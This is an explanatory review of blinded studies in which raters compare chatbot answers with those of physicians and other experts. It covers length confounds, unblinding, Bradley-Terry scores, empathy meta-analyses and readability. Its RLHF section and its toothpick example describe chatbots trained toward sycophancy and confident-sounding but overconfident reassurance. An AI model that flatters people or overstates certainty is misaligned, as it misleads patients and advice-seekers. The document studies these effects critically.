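# Blinded studies in which raters prefer AI answers to expert human answers

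## What a blinded comparison of AI and expert answers measures

In a blinded comparison, people judge answers without knowing who or what wrote them. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have used such tests to compare AI chatbots' answers with those of human experts, including physicians, an ethics columnist, advice columnists and crisis responders. The judges, called raters, may be laypeople, professionals or the person who asked the question. The human-written answer is called the human comparator, and the preference rate is the share of comparisons in which raters choose the AI's answer.

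Raters have often preferred AI answers to expert answers. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, reported that raters preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of physicians on a public forum 78.6% of the time. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found a slight advantage for an OpenAI model in ethical advice. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, cited studies in which both physicians and consumers overwhelmingly preferred chatbot text.

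A preference for the AI's answer is hard to interpret. The rater may have recognised better advice, liked a longer or kinder text, or rejected an expert answer that was only two hurried lines.

### The usual design

Researchers usually begin with questions that an expert has already answered. Ayers and colleagues drew 195 exchanges at random from a Reddit forum where physicians with verified credentials volunteer replies. This method is inexpensive and provides real questions, but it means the human answers were written before the study began. Each physician was writing to one worried stranger in whatever time they had, and did not know that anyone would later grade the reply.

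The researchers then paste each question into a fresh chatbot session so that earlier questions cannot affect the answer. Some also give the chatbot an instruction. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, for example, used 100 questions from a German patient platform and a prompt telling ChatGPT to write as if it were a physician. Next, researchers delete phrases that reveal who wrote an answer, such as a statement that the writer is an AI. They also shuffle the order of the two answers and give them neutral labels.

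Raters read the question and both answers and say which answer is better. They usually also score each answer from 1 to 5. Ayers and colleagues had three health professionals judge every exchange on separate scales for information quality and empathy, then averaged their scores. The scores show how good raters thought each answer was, which their choice alone does not, since an AI answer could win every comparison with a 3 against the expert's 2.

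Both measures record how good an answer seems, not whether it is correct or helps. Ayers and colleagues defended averaging the raters' scores as a method for matters without a ground truth, such as judging figure skating. That is reasonable for empathy, but it fits less well when a forum user asks whether a splash of bleach in the eye will cause blindness, as one did. The raters considered accuracy only as one part of overall quality, and nobody scored it separately.

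### What blinding removes and what it leaves

Blinding keeps prejudice about the source from affecting ratings. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) measured how large that prejudice can be in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* They took 65 of the same forum questions and showed each of 1,454 Americans one answer, labeled as written by a physician or a chatbot. The label was true for some participants and false for others. On a 5-point empathy scale, the chatbot's answers averaged 3.65 when labeled as a physician's and 3.30 when labeled as a chatbot's. The physicians' answers averaged 2.58 and 2.33 under the same labels. So the label changed ratings by roughly a third of a point at most, while the text changed them by about a whole point. A study with true labels on every answer could not have separated the two effects.

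Even when answers are unlabeled, raters may work out from the wording which one is the AI's. This is called unblinding, and it lets their prejudice affect the ratings again. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. Most participants did little better than chance. Of 24 results on text, only two were reliably above 50%. One of these came from a small study of conversations, where participants judged correctly 85% of the time if the researchers had warned them that their partner might be an AI, and 52% of the time if not.

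Raters in a blinded comparison often know that a machine wrote one of the two answers. The raters in the forum study, for example, were co-authors of the paper. The figure for people who were warned may therefore be more relevant here, though it comes from very few people.

The review's count also calls for some caution for other reasons. Ramos calculated margins of error from the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each one judged, so a study with very few raters could hardly ever count as reliably above chance. For example, a study in which two admissions raters spotted AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy did not count as reliably above chance. Ramos also screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results, all from one database.

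Averages also hide differences between readers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which training raised readers' accuracy at identifying AI text only to about 55%, and other work in which people who use language models daily for writing identified AI non-fiction with high accuracy. Sometimes the blinding fails outright. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians compared ChatGPT's answers with those of a hospital's drug information service and recognised the chatbot's answers in 98.6% to 100% of cases. Length alone can reveal which answer came from the AI, as Harvard Health noted about the forum study in *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?*

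Researchers can measure how well raters recognize the AI's answers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations without knowing the source, then asked them which were written by humans and which by OpenAI's GPT-4. When researchers haven't checked this, the results of Ruben and colleagues hint at the direction of the error. Their participants gave text lower ratings when they believed a chatbot had written it. If other raters do the same, imperfect blinding makes a preference for the AI look smaller than it is and a preference for the experts look larger. Raters who are enthusiastic about AI would have the opposite effect.

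Even perfect blinding does not hide an answer's style. A rater may like tidy headings and a sympathetic opening without wondering who wrote them, and removing these features would change the answer.

### From a preference rate to a score

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, puts preference rates on a common scale. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, s, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

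P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Equal scores give a preference rate of 50%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the rate, so only the gap between them matters. Solving the formula for the gap gives ln(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds, where P is the preference rate. A GPT model's 57% preference rate against the New York Times ethics columnist corresponds to a gap of ln(0.57 / 0.43), or about 0.28. The forum study's 78.6% corresponds to ln(0.786 / 0.214), or about 1.30, which is more than four times as large.

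A gap of 1.30 could come from an excellent AI answer or from a poor human one. A pooled rate of 57% could mean that every rater leans slightly towards the AI on every question, or that the AI's answer is plainly better on 57% of questions and plainly worse on the other 43%. These would be very different findings for anyone who wanted to rely on the AI.

The gap in scores also doesn't show which features of the answers produced it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes clear that a score reflects whatever aspects of the answer the rater used. If a rater's score is a weighted sum of correctness, warmth and length, a more correct answer and one that is only longer can win by the same margin.

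Researchers can try to break the gap into parts by adding a term to the statistical model for each measurable feature. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) did this with about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models. With the models' identities and the other measured features held fixed, an answer with one standard deviation more variety of vocabulary than its rival had 16.8% higher odds of winning. The same difference in bold type went with 11.0% higher odds, and in length with 8.3%. In Bradley-Terry units, these are gaps of about 0.16, 0.10 and 0.08. Their sum, 0.34, is larger than the entire 0.28 gap above but much smaller than 1.30.

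This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because both sides in the French votes were AI models, and a chatbot may differ from a human in length and layout by much more than one standard deviation. Zilinskas and colleagues also could not tell whether these features bias voters or accompany real quality, since a longer answer may well be more complete. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by ten or more places in the ranking, but they found no sign that the new order tracked ability better.

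Using separate scales for separate qualities does not solve the problem either. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 AI answers that 1,396 people had rated on a 100-point scale. Of the features they measured, length had the strongest link with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. Longer answers also seemed more factual to people, but the density of numbers and names, a rough proxy for factual content, had almost no relation to how factual an answer seemed. Because AI answers are usually longer than human ones, raters may seem to prefer their quality when they are responding to their length. This is called the length confound, and it can also affect ratings on a scale labelled "quality".

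### The same judgments train the chatbots

Companies train chatbots on judgments much like the ones these studies collect, using a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human choices between answers to the same prompt and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high numbers from the reward model.

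The most common reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula. For each pair of answers, developers compute the probability that the model assigns to the human's choice, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.28 higher than the other, this penalty is 0.56; if it scores it 1.30 higher, the penalty falls to 0.24. Whether an answer is true affects the calculation only through people's choices. Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labellers may also reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear, especially that they are right) among the biases that can pass from such data into the finished model.

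RLHF is only part of how developers train current chatbots. They also reward correct answers directly in domains such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, and AI models now supply some of the preference judgments. Still, according to Lambert, the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

The chatbot was trained by a process close to having strangers score thousands of its draft replies and adjusting it to please them. The physician on the forum had no such training. If this training worked, raters should prefer the chatbot's answers at a high rate, whether it learned to give better advice or learned to produce the features that raters reward. A win in a blinded comparison therefore doesn't by itself show which of these it learned. Experiments on approval training try to tell them apart.

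### Five explanations for a preference

Raters may prefer the AI's answer because more of its content is correct, relevant and useful. If so, raters who know the subject well should also prefer it, and an independent check of the facts should favor it too.

Raters may also prefer the AI answer because the human expert knew just as much but put in less effort. Ruben and colleagues had research assistants code the forum answers without mentioning AI to them. On a 3-point scale for seeming hurried, the physicians' replies averaged 2.42 and the chatbot's 1.11. Effort is valuable to the person asking, and a machine can supply it easily because it doesn't tire. But more effort doesn't mean better judgment, and the preference should shrink when experts have time and a reason to write properly.

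Raters may also prefer AI answers for their length, headings and bold type, regardless of content. The cleanest way to test this is to vary the presentation while keeping the content fixed, or at least to compare answers of similar length.

Whether an answer agrees with the asker matters most when the asker has a stake, as in a quarrel with a partner. If sycophancy drives the preference for AI answers, people should favour the AI most when it takes their side, and bystanders should favour it less.

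Finally, the human comparator may be weak, meaning that the answers are a poor sample of what experts can do. This overlaps with low effort, but a careful reply from someone poorly suited to answer is also a weak comparator. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, which piloted a new scoring rubric, found that at least 45% of ratings were unfavourable to physician-tagged Reddit replies on nine of the ten qualities assessed. By contrast, at the hospital service that Krichevsky and colleagues studied, a senior physician approved every answer, and all three raters preferred the physicians' answers. This contrast is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the hospital study also used the early ChatGPT 3.5, its questions came from clinicians with difficult cases, and its raters could tell which answer was which.

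How well researchers can separate these explanations depends on the kind of question. Lambert contrasts asking who the president is with asking which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Whether two drugs interact is a factual question, like the first, so researchers can check both answers against the evidence, and raters who prefer the wrong one have made a mistake. There is no answer key for a question of value, such as whether to forgive a parent. Raters' preferences are then a large part of the evidence, and it is hardest to tell good advice from welcome advice. Many questions are of both kinds, as when a patient asks whether a lump is cancer. The patient wants the facts and some comfort, and a single vote for the better answer covers both.

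## ChatGPT and physicians on a public medical forum

Ayers and colleagues drew their sample from r/AskDocs, a section of Reddit with about 474,000 members, where a label marks the replies of verified physicians. They chose a public forum partly because they could not use messages from clinics. ChatGPT did not meet US privacy rules for health records at the time, and removing every identifying detail might have changed the questions.

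All 195 exchanges date from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, so no physician could have used it to write a reply. In late December the researchers gave each question in full to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times.

The questions averaged 180 words, the physicians' replies 52 and ChatGPT's 211. A quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer, and three quarters had 62 or fewer. Three quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168.

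The five raters worked in fields ranging from pediatrics to oncology. Three of them judged each exchange, and they preferred ChatGPT in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations (95% confidence interval, 75.0% to 81.8%). That interval is about as wide as 585 independent votes would produce. Because three votes on the same pair of answers are not independent, the real uncertainty is somewhat larger, but not nearly large enough to change the finding that most evaluations favored ChatGPT.

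ChatGPT also scored higher on both rating scales. For quality of information, where 3 meant acceptable and 4 meant good, ChatGPT averaged 4.13 and the physicians 3.26. For empathy, the averages were 3.65 and 2.15. The raters judged 27.2% of the physicians' replies less than acceptable in quality, compared with 2.6% of ChatGPT's. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies "empathetic" or higher, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

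Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that the raters were also co-authors, that there was no separate check on accuracy, that nobody had tested or validated the two scales beforehand, and that the raters may have mistaken extra length for empathy. No patients rated the answers, though some later accounts say they did. *The hope and the hype of artificial intelligence for syncope management*, a review for clinicians who treat fainting, reports that patients preferred the chatbot's responses nearly 80% of the time.

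### When the vote and the scores disagree

The paper summarizes six of the exchanges and gives the raters' scores. In one, a person with a lump on the head, a headache and a sore neck after running into a metal bar asked whether they needed to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs, such as vomiting, confusion and limb weakness, and told the person to rush to the emergency room if any appeared in the next 24 hours. ChatGPT also listed eight warning signs, but it recommended a medical evaluation in any case. It explained that a concussion can occur without loss of consciousness and that symptoms can take days to develop, and it suggested rest.

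All three raters chose ChatGPT's answer, though they gave the physician's reply a higher average score for quality, 4.67 against 4.33. With three raters, that difference amounts to one point from one rater, so it is best treated as a tie. The gap in empathy was much larger, with ChatGPT averaging 4.67 and the physician 2.33. The raters evidently considered something besides the quality of information when they chose the "better" answer. It may have been warmth or the fuller explanation, which a nervous person could reasonably want.

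Two of the three raters preferred the physician's answer to a question about a cough that had lasted three to four weeks, although ChatGPT's answer averaged a third of a point higher on both scales. ChatGPT suggested fluids, a humidifier, over-the-counter medicine and a visit to a health care provider. The physician wrote that a cough like this mostly just takes time, but that if it was worse at night, it might be mild asthma and an inhaler could be worth trying. Nobody recorded the raters' reasons. A plausible one is that the physician offered a specific idea about this patient, while ChatGPT's advice would have suited almost anyone with a cough.

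The case of a swallowed toothpick is more worrying. The physician wrote that the toothpick had probably passed into the intestines. ChatGPT's answer was that, without symptoms, it was safe to assume the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. James Davenport of the University of Bath considered the physician's version more accurate, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer, scoring its quality 4.67 against 3.33 for the physician's. If Davenport is right, three clinicians either missed the overconfidence or thought it mattered less than the rest of the answer. But this is one phrase in one exchange, and the physician's reply also included a rash line about how many people swallow razor blades without trouble.

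Davenport also suspected that raters mistook empathy for quality. The correlation between the two scores, 0.59 for the physicians' replies and 0.32 for ChatGPT's, partly fits this suspicion. But if raters were simply mistaking one for the other, one might expect similar correlations for both kinds of answer. Differences in effort could also explain the pattern. A physician with ten minutes may write a fuller and kinder reply than one with thirty seconds, which would make the two scores rise together. Time pressure doesn't affect ChatGPT's answers, so they would lack this link.

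### How much of the preference length can explain

Ayers and colleagues looked at the length confound by repeating their comparison on subsets of the exchanges. When they kept only the physicians' replies that were longer than the median, the preference rate for ChatGPT fell to 71.4%. Against the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. The Bradley-Terry model turns these rates into score gaps:

| Physicians' replies included | Preference rate for ChatGPT | Score gap |
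|---|---|---|
| All | 78.6% | 1.30 |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% | 0.92 |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% | 0.49 |

The gap shrinks by more than 60% from the first row to the last. The rows overlap, because the longest quarter is part of the longer half, and the pattern is clearer when they are separated. The longer half averages 71.4% and the whole sample 78.6%, so the shorter half must average about 85.8%, a gap of 1.80. Likewise, the replies between the median and the longest quarter average about 80.8%, a gap of 1.44. The gap therefore narrowed a little as the physicians' replies went from very short to short, and much more once they passed 62 words.

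The last figure is imprecise because the longest quarter contains only about 49 exchanges. The confidence interval for its preference rate runs from 54.0% to 69.3%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.16 to 0.81.

The comparison also isn't at equal length. Physicians' replies averaged 52 words, so the average lengths of the four quarters must add up to 208. Every reply in the two middle quarters had at least 17 words, which leaves an average of at most about 174 for the longest quarter. The true figure is probably well below that, while ChatGPT averaged 211, so even the longest quarter of physicians' replies were mostly shorter than ChatGPT's. Davenport concluded that a comparison at equal length might not favor ChatGPT, which is a fair guess given the trend in the table.

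The physicians chose how much to write, and those who wrote more may have had more time, known more about the condition, or cared more about the person asking. Any of these could improve a reply in ways that a rater ought to reward, so the table does not show that 60% of the preference was a liking for length.

Ruben and colleagues reprint an exchange in which cutting the physician's reply to 17 words would have removed its best content. A 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspected a narrowed aorta had read that people with the condition live to 35 on average. The physician wrote a long reply explaining that this figure describes people who never receive treatment, that the patient seemed to have none of the usual complications so far, and which tests would settle the diagnosis. ChatGPT's answer was also long. It defined the condition, said that the outlook depends on many factors, and advised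 trusting the health care team, but it never mentioned the statistic that had frightened the patient.

The questions may also differ in difficulty. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers about weight-loss surgery. They scored physicians' answers to medium and hard questions higher for completeness and empathy than physicians' answers to easy ones, and closer to the right length. If forum physicians do the same, the longest quarter of replies would include more answers to hard questions, and GPT-3.5 may have been weaker on those questions.

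Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of care only by controlling length. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) did this in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, in which oncology physicians rated answers to 200 questions. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) report in their systematic review, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, that all three chatbots in that study still scored higher than the physicians for empathy.

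Pfeiffer-Grötz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists*, asked dentists and ChatGPT to answer each of ten patient questions in four short sentences. Fifty patients scored ChatGPT's answers at 3.23 for empathy on a 4-point scale, while the dentists averaged between 1.73 and 2.14. Thirty other dentists rated the answers for quality, and their scores showed a similar gap. However, the final human answers came from only three dentists, and four short sentences from ChatGPT can still contain more words than four from a dentist.

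The review by Howcroft and colleagues also covers a small study of questions about breast reconstruction. By contrast, ChatGPT's full answers in this study were rated more empathetic than the clinicians', but when the researchers asked it to be brief, its remaining lead was no longer statistically significant. Together, these experiments suggest that length accounts for part of the advantage in empathy but not all of it. They provide less evidence about the overall preference, which fell so steeply on the forum.

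Treating length as a bias to subtract is also difficult because readers want an answer to be a certain length. Patients in the weight-loss surgery study rated length on a scale where 3 was ideal, lower was too short and higher was too long. The physicians' answers averaged 2.4, slightly further from ideal than the AI's 3.4. The patients found the physicians' answers almost as clear as the AI's (4.6 and 4.8 out of 5) but much less complete (3.4 and 4.5).

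How much a physician writes also depends on where they are writing. In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal that published the forum study, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) pointed out that the physicians wrote as people do on Reddit while ChatGPT wrote in its default style. They suggested that telling ChatGPT to answer like a Reddit user would have made a fairer test. That would have matched the answers more closely, but a patient who opens ChatGPT gets the default style, so the original comparison describes a choice people face, between a free forum and a free chatbot. It describes the choice between a chatbot and one's own doctor much less well.

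### The same replies before a lay audience

Ruben and colleagues addressed the objection that the raters were co-authors by recruiting 2,484 people in the United States through two online platforms. They kept the 1,454 who passed an attention check, correctly recalled who had supposedly written the reply, and could summarise the patient's question. Participants imagined being the patient, and each saw only one reply, so a physician's two-line reply could not look worse beside a 200-word reply from ChatGPT.

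Quality and trust, which participants also rated from 1 to 5, followed the same pattern as the empathy scores, with ChatGPT's replies ahead whichever source label the researchers had attached:

| | ChatGPT's reply | Physician's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, when told a physician wrote it | 4.19 | 3.22 |
| Quality, when told a chatbot wrote it | 3.94 | 3.10 |
| Trust, when told a physician wrote it | 3.94 | 3.12 |
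| Trust, when told a chatbot wrote it | 3.58 | 2.76 |

Laypeople saw a quality gap of 0.97 or 0.84 points, depending on the label, close to the 0.87 points that clinicians saw in the original study. This agreement makes it unlikely that the co-authors produced the result by favoring their own hypothesis. It doesn't show that the raters were right, since laypeople are poorly placed to notice a medical error and the clinicians weren't told to look for one.

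After the checks, 978 participants remained in the groups told that a physician wrote the reply, but only 476 in the groups told that a chatbot did. If the groups started out roughly equal, the checks removed far more people from the chatbot condition, and those who stayed may not be typical. This matters more for the effect of the source label than for the effect of the text. The paper also gives two different sizes for the empathy advantage. Its group averages imply about one point, but its direct replication test reports 3.25 for ChatGPT and 2.60 for the physicians, a difference of 0.65. The 3.25 is lower than ChatGPT's average under either label, and the paper doesn't explain why.

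Ruben and colleagues also left out physicians' replies that asked the patient for more information. Consultations in a clinic start with questions, but in a comparison of single replies, asking one looks like a failure to answer. Only 12 of the 195 replies in the original sample did this, so they can't have changed the forum result much, but the problem may be larger elsewhere. Burns and colleagues, who compared replies from a telehealth site with chatbot answers, noticed that the physicians' first replies were often a series of questions. The chatbots usually gave a ranked list of possible causes immediately, and sometimes asked questions as well.

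### Style and substance in the replies

To find out what the raters were responding to, Ruben and colleagues had eleven trained undergraduates score the replies for 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). Five or six of them scored each reply. The table gives the average scores and the effect size, which is the average difference between the two replies to a question divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A positive effect size means that ChatGPT's replies had more of the feature.

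| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validation of emotion | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Psychosocial information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
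| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Seeming hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |

As a rough test, a phrase is style rather than substance if it could move unchanged into a wrong answer. Praise for seeking help, validation, collaborative wording and a non-judgmental tone are all style by this test, although a frightened person may benefit from them. Biomedical information is the clearest case of substance, and ChatGPT's replies had considerably more of it. This is evidence against the view that raters preferred ChatGPT's replies for their manner alone.

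Other features fall between style and content. Encouraging follow-up is useful when the patient needs a doctor soon, but advice to consult a health care provider fits nearly any question and takes little effort to add. The coders counted step-by-step guidance and a clear breakdown of what to do as structure, so that category mixes layout with content. Reassurance in medicine is often a prediction that can be true or false, even though it sounds like style. For example, ChatGPT's answer told the person with bleach in their eye that blindness was unlikely.

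Seeming hurried had the largest effect, and it suggests a lack of effort more than a problem with style or knowledge. A statistical grouping of the features supports this interpretation. In the physicians' replies, seeming unhurried went together with validation, reassurance, listening and the other signs of warmth, while in ChatGPT's replies hurry and warmth varied separately.

The researchers then tested which groups of features predicted the lay participants' empathy scores. Together, the features accounted for 62% of the variation in scores for the physicians' replies, with warmth and structure the main predictors, but only 22% for ChatGPT's. Biomedical information and jargon, which formed one group, did not significantly predict empathy scores in either case. These models did not cover whether medical content made a reply seem better in quality.

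The students scored whether medical information was present, not whether it was correct. They also took frequency into account, and a reply with four times as many words has more room for the features they were counting. Some of the differences in the table would probably have been smaller if they had compared replies of equal length.

Burns and colleagues sorted the sentences of 100 physicians' replies and 200 chatbot answers by emotion and found no clear overall difference in the share of text that was compassionate. The wording differed more, which counting features can miss. A typical physician's line was "I understand your concern," while the chatbots tended to name the feeling, for example by saying it was understandable to feel lost and frustrated. Naming the feeling at least makes it appear that someone has read the message closely.

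How clinicians edit AI drafts can also help separate tone from content. Ayers and colleagues had proposed that chatbots draft replies for physicians to edit, and health systems soon tried this. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients in a working clinic system. Physicians with access to GPT-4 drafts sent longer replies, spent more time reading and saved no time replying. In the examples, they kept the pleasantries and made substantive changes to the rest. Some found the tone too nice, but the physicians in this study seem to have found the pleasantries worth keeping more often than the medical content.

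### The empathy advantage across studies

Later researchers repeated the comparison with other patients, specialties and models. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found ten suitable studies and pooled the empathy ratings from four of them. The studies used different scales, so the researchers expressed each result as a standardized mean difference, the gap between the AI and human averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The pooled difference was 1.02 in favor of AI (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen AI answer would be rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one about 76% of the time.

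The exact figure is uncertain because Richter and colleagues are inconsistent about which four studies they pooled. Their methods section lists the forum study, but their results section replaces it with a Chinese study of inflammatory bowel disease. The empathy scores they quote for the bowel disease study, 3.98 and 3.95, appear in that study as scores for overall quality. Howcroft and colleagues independently calculated effect sizes that allow a rough check. The plain average of the four results is about 1.08 with the forum study included, and about 0.60 if the bowel disease study replaces it and counts as zero.

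The larger review by Howcroft and colleagues is a better guide. It pooled 13 studies and found an overall result of 0.87, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.20. But the individual results ranged from −0.99, in a study where dermatologists easily beat ChatGPT, to 2.08, in one where GPT-4 answered patients' complaints in place of a hospital's patient relations officers. The forum study, which made the finding famous, had the second-highest result of the 13, at 1.91.

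The source of the human answers seems to matter. Five of the pooled studies took their questions from public forums, and their effects average about 1.31. The other eight average 0.62. Clinicians replied to their own patients with access to the records in only two studies, which had effects of 0.48 and −0.99. The studies also differ in their raters, models and specialties, so the source of the answers may not explain the difference, but this pattern would be expected if internet volunteers are a weak human comparator. Ruben and colleagues warned that the anonymous forum replies in their own data probably do not fairly represent how physicians treat patients they are responsible for.

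In the bowel disease study, *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (2025), raters chose ChatGPT's answer in 48.4% of 1,578 evaluations, which shows no preference either way. They rated 76% of ChatGPT's answers as good or very good, close to the 78.5% in the forum study. They rated 69.4% of the doctors' answers that highly, compared with 22.1% in the forum study. ChatGPT seems to have performed about as well as before and lost its lead because the doctors wrote better answers. The raters, who were different people in a different country, may also have been more generous overall, but that would have raised ChatGPT's scores too.

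Raters can find a chatbot's answers more empathetic and still prefer those of physicians. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, a Chinese study of questions about autism, reports average empathy ratings of 3.64 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the physicians. According to Richter and colleagues, its raters preferred the physicians' answers in 46.9% of cases, ChatGPT's in 34.9%, and a second chatbot's in the rest. The raters also found the physicians' answers slightly more useful. Empathy may matter even less when clinicians ask the questions, as in the hospital study by Krichevsky and colleagues.

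Nearly all of these raters were judging on patients' behalf. Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, came closer to patients' own views by asking people with cancer, who also rated the chatbots' answers as more empathetic than the physicians'. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* compared messages to cancer patients from physicians and a chatbot. A patient panel trusted both about equally for general education, but for medical decisions the panel rated 49.5% of the physicians' messages "mostly trustworthy" and only 11.7% of the chatbot's.

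### Whether patients can read the longer answers

An answer can seem thorough and kind to a clinician and still be too hard for the person who needs it. Researchers usually measure this with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the number of years of US schooling a reader needs:

Grade level = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Long sentences and long words raise the result. The total length of the text, headings, the order of ideas and the reader's familiarity with the subject do not affect it. The formula can therefore fail to reflect how tiring a very long answer is to read and how much a clear layout helps.

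Burns and colleagues applied it to 100 questions from iCliniq, a telehealth site where people can pay to ask a physician, and to answers that GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave to the same questions in May 2025:

| | Average words | Grade level |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 193.5 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 476.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 889.1 | 11.3 |

The American Medical Association recommends that patient materials be written at or below a sixth-grade reading level. Answers from the physicians, GPT-4o and Gemini were all above that level, Gemini's by the most. GPT-4o's answers were less than one grade level harder to read than the physicians'.

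Physicians on this site wrote almost four times as much as the Reddit volunteers, and nearly as much as GPT-3.5 had written in 2022. The newer chatbots' answers were two to four times longer still. Physicians may therefore not close the gap in length by writing more if chatbots keep writing more too. Burns and colleagues didn't collect preferences, so their study can't show whether readers would prefer 889-word answers or tire of them.

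Other studies of readability have had mixed results. According to Richter and colleagues, the bowel disease study found ChatGPT's answers and the doctors' about equally readable, at roughly a seventh-grade level, while another study found AI drafts of messages to patients slightly harder to read than those of clinic staff. The difficulty of chatbots' answers seems to be largely a default that prompting can change. *Readability and Information Quality in Cancer Information* found that asking a chatbot to write at a sixth-grade level made its answers easier to read, with no significant change in the quality of the information.

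In one of the studies that Richter and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in plainer language. Patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10, and the time needed to explain a report fell from 35 minutes to 10. The rewrites were compared with standard reports written for other doctors, which are easier to beat than a physician's explanation to a patient.

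## Specialist questions judged by specialists

Patients asked most of the questions in these studies. Krichevsky and colleagues studied the harder questions that clinicians ask, using 70 consecutive queries sent to the drug information center at Hannover Medical School in Germany between June and October 2023. Physicians and pharmacists at the center draft the answers for a senior physician to approve.

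All but two of the queries were about individual patients. More than half involved drugs whose effects might add up or counteract each other, and 30% involved dosing, for example in patients with failing kidneys. The researchers entered each query in the original German, left hospital abbreviations unexplained, and did not tell ChatGPT to answer as a pharmacologist. Three raters then read each query with both answers: a resident with one year of experience, a resident with four, and a clinical pharmacologist with 23.

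They preferred the physicians' answers in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases, or 97% to 100%. ChatGPT won only 3 of the 210 comparisons. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the physicians led by about 4.2, whereas ChatGPT led by 1.30 on the Reddit forum. The 4.2 estimate is imprecise because ChatGPT received only three votes, but the reversal is very large.

### Why the forum result reversed

Krichevsky and colleagues borrowed the forum study's 5-point scale for quality of information and its method of hiding the source, which makes the two studies easy to compare:

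| | Reddit forum | Hannover |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Members of the public | Clinicians, mostly about one patient |
| Language | English | German |
| ChatGPT model | GPT-3.5, December 2022 | GPT-3.5, May to September 2023 |
| Who wrote the human answers | Volunteer physicians | A staffed service with senior approval |
| Length of physicians' answers | 52 words | 77 words |
| Length of ChatGPT's answers | 211 words | 186 words |
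| Quality of physicians' answers | 3.26 | 5 |
| Quality of ChatGPT's answers | 4.13 | 2 |
| Preference rate for ChatGPT | 78.6% | 1.4% |

The lengths and quality scores are averages for the forum and medians for Hannover, so small differences between the columns mean little.

A preference for long answers alone doesn't explain the Hannover result, because ChatGPT's answers were again more than twice as long as the physicians'. The Hannover physicians wrote somewhat more than the forum volunteers, but that can't explain the reversal either. More than half of their answers were as long as those in the longest quarter of the volunteers' answers, and ChatGPT still won 62.0% of the comparisons in that quarter.

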